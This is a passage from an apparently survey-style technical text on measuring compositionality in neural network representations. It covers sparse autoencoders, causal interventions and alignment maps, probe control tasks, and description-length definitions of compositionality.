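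These results support the later conclusion except when there were 100 parts. In that case, the Top-K SAE found directions close to the true ones (average cosine similarity 0.93). Sparse coding with those directions reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations, although only about half of the features that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct. Replacing the encoder can evidently help once the directions are nearly right.

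Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification tasks. For Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent with sparse coding and a learned dictionary, 95.6 percent with a linear probe and 94.6 percent with a Top-K SAE. For Pythia 70M, the scores were 92.4, 92.2 and 92.2 percent, in the same order. The differences are small. These results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but the tasks did not hold out any combinations, so they did not test whether it handles new ones better.

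### Relations and echo features

If the network simply adds parts together, even a perfect dictionary of those parts can't capture their order, because a sum is the same in any order. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a duck sitting on a capybara would then have the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

One solution is to transform one of the vectors before adding it. If x is the animal on top and y is the one below, the representation could be

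x + Ay,

where A is a fixed matrix. This is a special case of the rule that Andreas used in his communication game. The two scenes now have different vectors, duck + A(capybara) and capybara + A(duck). But an SAE trained on such vectors would probably find two directions for each animal, one for when it is on top and one for when it is below. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. With m animals there would be 2m directions, and nothing in the SAE's dictionary would indicate that "duck" and "A(duck)" represent the same animal.

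Echo features are a little like the preposition features, since each represents a concept in a particular setting. However, there are far fewer of them than memorised combinations, because m animals form m² ordered pairs. If a network combined its vectors by multiplication, as in a tensor product, all m² pairs could be features for the SAE to learn, and many would be too rare for it to do so. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that an SAE might find features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is so rare.

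They describe these arguments as conjectural, and propose looking for echoes by checking whether a single matrix A maps many features onto their partners. If it does, the partners are probably not independent. We could test this by estimating A from some of the animals and using it to predict the "below" direction of an animal left out of the estimate. The prediction should fail if the features are memorised pairs of an animal and a position.

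SAE results on relational data can be hard to interpret. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a small two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts such as where Alice lives. Its first layer marks each fact with an address that is almost exactly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, which accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in the addresses. SAEs trained on these activations had no clean single feature for a whole address, although the model still solved the task perfectly with their reconstructions. The paper presents this as something SAEs miss, but a dictionary of parts would also lack such a feature, since it would use one direction for Alice and another for the relation. Deciding whether the SAE failed would require checking whether it found those two directions.

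### Telling parts from combinations

An SAE can have low reconstruction error and few active features whether its dictionary contains parts or combinations, so these measures can't distinguish the two. Counting how many directions the dictionary gains as the data grows can help. If we add a fourth colour to a dataset with three shapes, a dictionary of parts needs one new direction, while a dictionary of combinations needs three, one for each shape. The count is informative only if the SAE had room for the extra directions, because a small dictionary may share directions for lack of space.

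A held-out combination gives more direct evidence. We can train an SAE without any red squares and then try to reconstruct them from its directions. The SAE's encoder may fail on a new combination even if the dictionary contains the right directions, so using only the encoder would not be a fair test of the dictionary. Sparse coding avoids this problem. In the example, it can fully reconstruct the red square from the six parts but not from the eight combinations. Researchers can rarely run this test on language models because, according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark holds out known combinations of natural-language concepts.

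If an SAE learns nine directions, the network may have nine separate features, or the SAE may have memorised sums of six. We can tell which by checking whether the nine directions themselves form an additive code. If the network has an additive code like the one above, they do, and we can break them down further into colours and shapes. If it has a local code, the nine directions are at right angles and can't be broken down this way.

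## Causal tests: removing or swapping a part of the computation

The vectors at a layer can have a regular structure that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a network is given the nine coloured shapes and only has to name the shape. One layer stores a number for the colour and a number for the shape, and the next layer multiplies the colour number by zero. The vectors form a perfect additive code, and a classifier could read the colour from them without error, but the colour has no effect on the rest of the computation.

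To find this out, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing something inside the network while it runs and observing the effect on the output. Here, changing the colour number has no effect, but changing the shape number from the value for circles to the value for squares makes the network output "square" although its input is a circle. Soulos and colleagues intervened in this way when they replaced "opposite" with "around" inside a vector, and McCoy and colleagues did so when they edited the vectors of GPT-OSS.

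Both readings of compositionality require only that a suitable rule exist, whether or not the network uses it. Interventions provide evidence about what Nefdt calls the process, in this case whether a particular network gets its output by computing something for each part and combining the results. The network's answers alone can't show this. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Break It Down* that a system could represent colour and shape separately and still label a blue circle red, because it assigns a very low probability to blue things.

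### Removing half of a rule

Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In one task, each picture contains two shapes. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could get the right answers by checking the two conditions separately and combining the results, or by comparing each picture with stored templates of pictures that follow the rule. Two other tasks each pair one of these conditions, "inside" or "touching", with a condition on the number of shapes.

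After training, Lepori and colleagues froze the weights and looked for a subnetwork that checks only whether one shape is inside the other. They used a mask that assigns each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove). They trained the mask until the remaining weights could solve a new task in which only "inside" matters, with a small penalty for every weight kept to favour small subnetworks. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that is always exactly 0 or 1, so the mask starts with values in between, and training gradually pushes them to 0 or 1. Finally, they inverted the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else.

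They tested both pieces on two sets of pictures. In each set, three of the four pictures meet both conditions. The odd one out fails only "inside" in the first set and only "touching" in the second. If the network checks the conditions separately, the accuracies should look like this:

| | Odd picture fails "inside" | Odd picture fails "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork for "inside" alone | High | Low |
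| Network without that subnetwork | Low | High |

If the network uses templates for the whole rule, removing the subnetwork should do equal damage in both columns.

The image networks were ResNet50, a wider version of it, and a vision transformer. The vision transformer was excluded from the analysis because it never reached 90 percent accuracy. The language model was the four-layer BERT-Small. In one of its tasks, three of the four sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, such as "the surgeon that the architects hate laughs", and in the fourth only one of the two is singular. The other language task uses nouns and reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Lepori and colleagues trained three networks for each task and three masks for each condition. Every network in the analysis scored at least 99.4 percent on its full rule except one ResNet50, which scored 75.9 percent.

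In all sixteen combinations of architecture, task and condition, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own condition than on the other one. The removal results were less consistent, with a significant difference (at the 0.05 level) in eight of the sixteen.

A significant difference for only one of the two subnetworks is also limited evidence of separate parts. If detecting contact is more fragile than detecting number, removing almost any large set of weights would hurt performance on "touching" more, and the subnetwork for "touching" would pass the test even if the network had no separate parts. The subnetwork for number would then fail, so a convincing result requires both removals to produce significant differences. Both did in only two of the eight pairings of architecture and task: ResNet50 on "inside" and number, and BERT-Small on pronouns.

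Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. They again found subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other, so the first row of the table is not evidence of what a network has learned. Removing these subnetworks had different effects than in trained networks. A random ResNet50 fell to chance on everything, and a random BERT-Small often showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. However, the trained ResNet50's results did not differ significantly from those of random networks for either condition of the "inside" and "touching" rule, or for number when paired with "touching".

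The comparison favours the trained networks somewhat. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the masking procedure and kept the one that found the subnetwork whose removal best fitted the prediction on validation data. They then reused those settings for the random networks. A fairer control would have repeated the search for the random networks.

They suggest that ResNet50 checks "touching" in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely. The mask sizes don't fit this well. In two of the three networks, the mask for "touching" kept between six and eight million weights, while the mask for number kept fewer than 700,000.

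Removal separated the conditions more reliably when the language model, BERT-Small, started from pretrained weights, although two of the three pretrained networks never properly learned the pronoun task with singular nouns (65.5 and 63.5 percent). Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images made no clear difference.

The parts in these experiments are conditions that a researcher must name in advance, and the rule that combines them is a simple "and". Lepori and colleagues do not settle how having separate subnetworks relates to success on new combinations. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues had found that subnetworks for one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions.

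### Swapping one value for another

Removing a subnetwork can show that the network needs it for a task, but not what information it supplies. A more precise intervention replaces an internal value with the one the network computes for a different input. In causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, a researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to some part of the network, and makes the same replacement in both. If the algorithm describes how the network works, the algorithm and the network should give the same output after every replacement.

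Suppose the algorithm for the coloured shapes finds the colour, finds the shape and outputs both names. The base, the input whose computation we change, is a red circle. The source, the input that supplies the new value, is a blue square. If we replace only the base's colour value with the source's, the algorithm outputs "blue circle".

Suppose that the network numbers the colours 1, 2 and 3 (red, green, blue) and the shapes 1, 2 and 3 (circle, square, triangle), and stores the sum of the two numbers in one unit and the difference, colour minus shape, in another:

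red circle = (2, 0)

blue square = (5, 1)

Neither unit stands for colour. Copying the first unit from the blue square would give (5, 0), which matches none of the nine inputs. We therefore need an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the network's vector into new coordinates. Here the map takes half the sum and half the difference of the two units:

red circle → (1, 1)

blue square → (3, 2)

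The first coordinate is now the colour and the second is the shape. Changing the red circle's colour to blue gives (3, 1), and inverting the map turns this into (4, 2). We put (4, 2) into the network in place of (2, 0) and run the later layers. The swap has succeeded if the network answers "blue circle".

The additive equation for held-out combinations also predicts the vector (4, 2) from the red circle, the red square and the blue square. The swap is a stronger test because the later layers must also treat the result as a blue circle. It would have failed if the layer had a single unit that numbered the nine inputs from 1 to 9. A linear map could only rescale that number, so the swap would copy the whole blue square and the network would answer "blue square".

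With nine inputs there are 81 pairs of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In practice nobody knows the right map beforehand, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains a map on many swaps while the network's own weights stay fixed. They used rotations, which are linear, but the definition allows any invertible function.

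### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task. Under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs have different vectors at every layer.
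3. At every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate in a suitable order, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues makes the second assumption plausible for language models. Under the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes.

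The proof chooses a map in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. For the nine shapes, we can number the inputs from 1 to 9 and map the red circle to (1, 1), the red square to (2, 2) and so on, with the blue square at (8, 8). We call the first coordinate "colour" and the second "shape". Swapping the colour from the blue square into the red circle then gives (8, 1). No input has these coordinates, so the inverse map can send them to any unused vector that makes the network answer "blue circle". There are 72 such mixtures of two different inputs, and each gets its own vector. The map is a lookup table for swaps, and it would work just as well if we had called the first coordinate "shape".

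The construction resembles the recoding of arbitrary meanings as compositional:

| | Recoding meanings | Aligning an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any assignment of meanings | Any algorithm for a task that the network solves |
| New code | Each new meaning identifies its expression | Each new coordinate identifies the input |
| Combinations | A separate entry for each | A separate vector for each mixture, chosen for its output |
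| Way back | Each new meaning yields the old one | The map is invertible |

Zadrozny could choose the composition rule as well as the new meanings, so he needed no assumptions about the old ones. Sutter and colleagues have to work with the network's later layers as they are, so they assume that for each output, some vector leads to it. They also assume that coordinates have unlimited precision. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so one such coordinate couldn't distinguish a million sentences.

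Westerståhl's objection to Zadrozny also applies here. The theorem shows that some map exists, but not whether a rotation or another simple map would work for a particular network.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Existence proofs don't guarantee that training will find the map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to decide whether it is true that either both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair separately. With linear maps, the accuracy of swaps dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With flexible nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Swap accuracy with the most complex map also exceeded 80 percent on a network with random weights.

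The second task is to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names, as in Makelov and colleagues' example about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps achieved perfect swaps on randomly initialised models of every size, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start.

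The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task, but they work for a similar reason. A swap between two sentences produces a set of coordinates that belongs to neither, and the inverted map can send it to a vector from which the random later layers happen to produce the right name. In that case the map is performing the task. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual wrong answer.

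Flexible maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first of the four items, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the vectors do seem to contain the item.

### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, much as Zadrozny allowed only polynomials. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps worked well only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. This seems to favour linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. The restriction also assumes that networks encode variables linearly. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it, leading researchers to reject a correct algorithm.

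Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe an absurd rule under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose, however, that one unit g is −1 for men and 1 for women and does nothing, while another unit n makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. For "the man" and "the woman" alike, n is −1. Now choose the linear map

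(g, n) → (g, n − 2g).

The map sends "the man" to (−1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with the one from "the woman" gives (1, 1), and inverting the map gives g = 1 and n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The swap has connected two units that are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such connections in Pythia 1B, using maps that add only a small linear step to a rotation. They also found one for a more plausible algorithm. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for carrying the one. Replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found such a variable with the slightly more flexible maps, after searches using rotations had failed.

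They then removed the two directions that the map relied on. The model's accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1. This suggests that the model barely needs these directions to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component. They found further evidence by moving the vector to many points in the plane of those two directions. Carrying and non-carrying problems were separated along one direction, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

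In a 2024 dispute over similar illusions, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be legitimate even if it moves the vector in a direction that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues accept that this alone doesn't disqualify an intervention, but they object to combining causally unrelated directions.

### New inputs and control tasks

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs absent from its training data. In the 2025 experiments, the maps for random models worked on new test sentences, but those sentences used names from the training data. Accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, perhaps because the map had memorised a suitable vector for each name.

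Requiring success on new inputs therefore helps, but the researcher has to decide how much they must differ from the training examples. For the coloured shapes, the researcher could train the map without any swap that should produce "blue circle" and then test it on those swaps. A failure would be ambiguous, because the map might have had too few examples. The requirement also doesn't exclude the false rule about gender and verbs, since the linear map for that rule worked on held-out sentences.

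Researchers faced a similar difficulty with probes, classifiers that can score well by learning the task themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's score with its score on a control task that uses random labels. If the real task is to label parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech labelling.

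The method assumes that only the probe can supply the random labels. But a vector that identifies its word also determines the word's random label, so the probe only has to learn which label goes with which word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 percent on such a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments suggested the opposite.

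A control task is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Vectors from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. The average difference was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

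Swaps can be compared with a control, either an untrained network, as with additive structure, or a false algorithm. Neither establishes how large the difference from the control must be, and each checks only for the shortcut the researcher thought of. These controls can still undermine a result. The maps used to find a carrying variable in Llama are of the same kind as those that made a verb's number depend on its subject's gender, so their success with carrying is weak evidence that the model adds by carrying.

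## Description length as a measure of compositionality

A lookup table satisfies both readings of compositionality, so the tests described so far have to exclude such tables by restricting the composition rule or trying it on new combinations. Another option is to allow any rule and measure how many bits it takes to write down, so that a long table counts against the system.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a definition in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. (The conference version appeared in 2025 as *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*.) Like Zadrozny, they argue that any function satisfies the usual principle, even one that treats every phrase as an idiom. They also object that the principle needs expressions and their structure to be supplied, since a network's vectors don't include them, and that it only gives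 a yes-or-no answer about whether something is compositional.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and stops. Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

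The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. For example, a long text may have a high complexity, but its complexity given the same text backwards is tiny. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object, because a program in one language can run programs written in the other.

### Sentences, rule and errors

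Let Z be a table of a network's vectors, with one row for each input. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for printing a compositional Z has four components:

- the language p, which assigns a probability to every possible sentence
- the sentences W, one for each row, written in symbols from a finite vocabulary
- the rule f, which turns each sentence into a predicted vector
- the corrections, which make up for any errors in the predictions.

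The total length is

K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

For pictures, the "sentences", which are not in English, might list the objects in each scene and how the objects are related. More common sentences take fewer bits, so a sentence with probability 1/8 takes three bits and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. The corrections take more bits the further the real vectors are from the predicted ones. The vectors have to be rounded first, since an exact real number could take infinitely many bits.

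The score, which Elmoznino and colleagues call representational compositionality, is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f)).

The numerator is the cost of specifying the vectors from scratch, and the denominator is the cost once we have the sentences. Dividing out gives

C(Z) = 1 + (K(p) + K(W|p)) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f)),

so a high score requires sentences that carry a lot of information, together with a short rule and small errors. If a network gives every input the same vector, there is nothing for the sentences to specify and the score is about 1. If the vectors are unrelated to each other, the rule has to be a long table. If they vary smoothly, like points on a curve, no finite vocabulary describes them exactly and the corrections are expensive.

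The sentences, language and rule in this definition are whichever ones make the program shortest, whereas for tree reconstruction error the researcher supplies the trees and the form of the rule. Elmoznino and colleagues also define a second score, Cᴸ(Z), for cases in which the sentences are already known, such as the messages in a communication game.

### Ten thousand combinations, or nine

Suppose that every combination of 100 colours and 100 shapes occurs once, in random order, and that each vector takes 1,000 bits. If the vectors are unrelated, the rule is a lookup table of 10,000 vectors, or ten million bits. If they form an additive code, the rule needs only 200 vectors, one for each colour and shape, and a short instruction to add them. In both cases the sentences take about 133,000 bits in total, because specifying one of 10,000 combinations takes about 13.3 bits.

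| | 100 colours, 100 shapes | 3 colours, 3 shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the lookup table | 10,000 | 9 |
| Vectors in the additive code | 200 | 6 |
| Score with the lookup table | 1.01 | 1.003 |
| Score with the additive code | 1.66 | 1.005 |

These scores leave out the small number of bits needed to describe the language and the instructions. Those bits matter with only nine inputs, because the additive code saves just three vectors. If each vector took 100 bits instead of 1,000, the saving would be 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of program. The instruction to look up two vectors and add them could use up most of that, and switching to another programming language could change the description length by even more.

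Exceptions lower the score gradually. If 50 of the 10,000 combinations are irregular and need their own vectors, the rule has 250 vectors and the score falls from 1.66 to 1.53.

The score also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose nine unrelated vectors occur 1,000 times each. The table still takes 9,000 bits, but the sentences now take about 28,500, so the score is 4.2. This is far higher than the score for the additive code with 10,000 combinations, even though the nine vectors have no parts in common. Scores are therefore comparable only between datasets of the same size and with the same amount of repetition.

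### Vectors built from known rules

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested the definition on artificial vectors. They had built the vectors themselves, so they could calculate every term without searching for the shortest program. In the basic version, they drew 1,000 random sentences of 16 words from a vocabulary of ten. Each word had a list of four random numbers, and joining the lists gave a vector of 64 numbers, to which they added a little noise. They then varied one setting at a time:

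- Longer sentences, with the length of the vector unchanged, raised the score.
- Enlarging the vocabulary raised the score at first and then lowered it.
- Giving each word a longer list lowered the score, because more of the information came from the words and less from combining them.
- Giving lists to groups of words, as if every group were an idiom, lowered the score.

They consider all four results intuitive. Topographic similarity, their comparison measure, showed the opposite trend for sentence length and list length, and was highest when the vocabulary had only one word.

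The differences in score can be small. If we round the numbers to the nearest hundredth, the formula gives about 1.41 when each word has its own list, 1.39 when each pair of words does, and 1.03 when each group of four does. The first two scores are close because nearly all of the denominator describes the noise. Rounding to the nearest thousandth would lower the first score to about 1.15, even though the vectors come from the same rule.

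For groups of four, the table contains 160,000 numbers, while the 1,000 vectors contain 64,000. Listing the vectors would therefore be shorter, so the program that Elmoznino and colleagues used to calculate the score cannot be the shortest one. Knowing how data was generated doesn't guarantee knowing its shortest description, although here the score would be low either way.

In a second set of tests, Elmoznino and colleagues combined word vectors according to a grammar, with a separate matrix for each grammatical rule. Grammars with more rules scored lower because each matrix makes f longer. They describe these experiments as checks on whether the definition matches intuition, not as a practical way to measure compositionality.

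### Estimating the length by learning

For real data, they estimated the denominator with prequential coding. One records the first item in full, trains a model on it and uses the model to predict the second item. Recording the second item takes one bit if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2, and six bits if the probability was 1/64. One then retrains the model on both items, predicts the third, and so on. The total number of bits estimates the combined length of the rule and the errors, and it is low if the model learns to predict well from a few examples. This is similar to testing on held-out data at every step, though an item may repeat a combination that the model has already seen.

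They applied the method to a game in which a speaker network describes objects to a listener network. Each of the 64 objects had two attributes with eight possible values each, and every message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. In some runs, new networks periodically replaced the old ones and learned from their messages, a procedure called iterated learning. Earlier studies had found that this procedure makes languages more compositional, since a language with simple rules is easier to pass on. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a counting argument for why compositional languages have shorter descriptions. Most one-to-one pairings of objects and messages have no description much shorter than a full list. In this game a full list has 64 entries, while a language that uses one symbol for each attribute can be described with 16, one for each attribute value.

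Specifying one of 64 objects takes six bits, so Elmoznino and colleagues set K(Z) at 64 × 6 = 384 bits. Over five runs, the languages from iterated learning had much shorter estimated descriptions than the others, and therefore higher scores. Ordinary training produced a score of 1, which they interpret as an entirely arbitrary language. That interpretation is too strong, because prequential coding can overestimate the shortest description but not underestimate it. The true score could be higher if the small network used for the estimate was slow to learn a rule that the languages followed.

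They also compared natural languages. They took 414,010 English image captions, translated them into French, Spanish, German and Japanese with a large translation model, and used the vectors from a multilingual sentence encoder as the meanings. To estimate the denominator, they trained a network with the same architecture to predict the vectors from the sentences. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for all the languages instead of estimating it, so the scores are only relative. The four translated languages had roughly equal scores, with Japanese slightly higher. Topographic similarity was close to zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese.

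Elmoznino and colleagues take this as support for the view that all natural languages are about equally compositional. The evidence is weak, because the results may reflect the models more than the languages. The captions were translations of the same English sentences, and the encoder was probably trained to give translations similar vectors. The network used for the estimate also started with the encoder's word vectors, so the estimate left out the information needed to learn what the words mean. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the translation model and the encoder may have had less training in some languages, and that the encoder's vectors are an imperfect substitute for meaning.

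### Uncomputable lengths and untrained networks

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as upper semicomputable, meaning that a search can find shorter and shorter programs but can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest. C(Z) is a ratio of two such lengths, so overestimating both can make the ratio too high or too low.

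Elmoznino and colleagues reply that Kolmogorov complexity is a useful concept even though it is uncomputable, and that compression methods can estimate it. To estimate C(Z), they propose training a network to translate vectors into sentences and back, with a penalty for improbable sentences. They have not tried this, and they expect the result to depend on the architecture, training settings and amount of data. They concede that methods restricted to linear rules may be more stable, but they see an advantage in an abstract definition because researchers can design different estimators for it.

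However, an exact calculation could give an untrained network a higher score than the additive code. A computer normally generates the network's "random" weights from a single number, called a seed, so a short program containing the seed and the architecture can recreate the network and, given the input sentences, reproduce all its vectors exactly. If that program took 50,000 bits, the formula would give a score of about 3.7 for the 10,000 coloured shapes, compared with 1.66 for the additive code. Recreating a trained network would usually take far more bits, because the program would have to include the weights or the training data.

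The exact score could therefore rank an untrained network above a trained one with a clear additive code. The estimates avoid this only because no ordinary learning method would find the seed. In practice, the estimates measure how easily a particular kind of model can learn to predict the vectors from the sentences. That may be closer to what most people mean by compositional, but it makes the choice of model part of the definition.

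The score is also graded, while each of the classical readings is either true or false of a system. The definition sets no minimum score for being compositional. Elmoznino and colleagues reply that compositionality should be a matter of degree. English has idioms and words whose meanings vary with context, but people still regard it as largely compositional.

Program length can also give a yes-or-no criterion. Redhardt and colleagues call a family of tasks compositional if different combinations of parts always give different tasks and the shortest program for the composition rule grows less than exponentially with the number of parts in a task. A lookup table grows exponentially, so it fails. The choice of programming language no longer matters, since it changes the length by at most a fixed amount. But the criterion depends on how program length grows as parts are added, so it doesn't apply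 to a fixed set like the nine coloured shapes.

### Programs and libraries

Elmoznino has since developed a different definition, which involves neither sentences nor meanings. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) explains it with computer programs. Programmers put code that they use repeatedly into functions, and a program's library is its collection of such functions. The same program can be written with many different libraries, so Elmoznino and colleagues consider the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and its library.

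Suppose that a program has two halves and each calculates the length of a vector once. Turning this calculation into a function would not shorten either half on its own, but it can shorten the whole program, which uses the calculation twice. The library for the whole program then contains a function that was in neither half's library, and this is called novel compositional structure. There is no novel structure if both halves already use the same library, or if they are unrelated and the new library just puts the two old ones side by side.

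For other kinds of data, a model replaces the library. Let mₓ be the simplest model that gives the shortest description of x, counting both the model and the details that it leaves out. If x consists of the parts a and b, the amount of novel structure is

K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole given the models of the parts. One can divide the parts again and repeat the calculation, which shows at what scale the structure appears.

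This differs from asking whether a whole follows from its parts. If we know eight of the coloured shapes and their additive code, the red square is predictable. Adding it leaves the best model unchanged, so the amount of novel structure is zero. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues regard their definition as complementary to the classical one.

They tested it by generating data with high scores. They evolved strings of 128 symbols over 2,000 generations, using grammars with replacement rules as the models. For example, A can stand for 01 and B for AA, so B stands for 0101. For comparison, they evolved other strings to maximise total structure. In ten runs of each kind, the strings evolved for high scores had fewer and shorter rules, but the rules were more deeply nested. In a similar experiment with small images, selecting for high scores produced repeated motifs, while selecting for total structure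 often produced unrelated bands of colour. They ran the image experiment only three times and concede that it is hard to judge visually whether the images contain a hierarchy.

The strings had nested rules, as expected, because the score rewarded new rules at every scale. The experiments show that the formula favours structures that people would call compositional, but none of the experiments measured a trained network's representations. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues also haven't established whether the scores stay stable when the compression method changes.

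The result also depends on how one divides the data into parts. They conjecture that the natural division is the one with the largest total score, but leave the question open. The 2024 definition avoided this choice because the shortest program determined the parts, but the newer definition requires it again.
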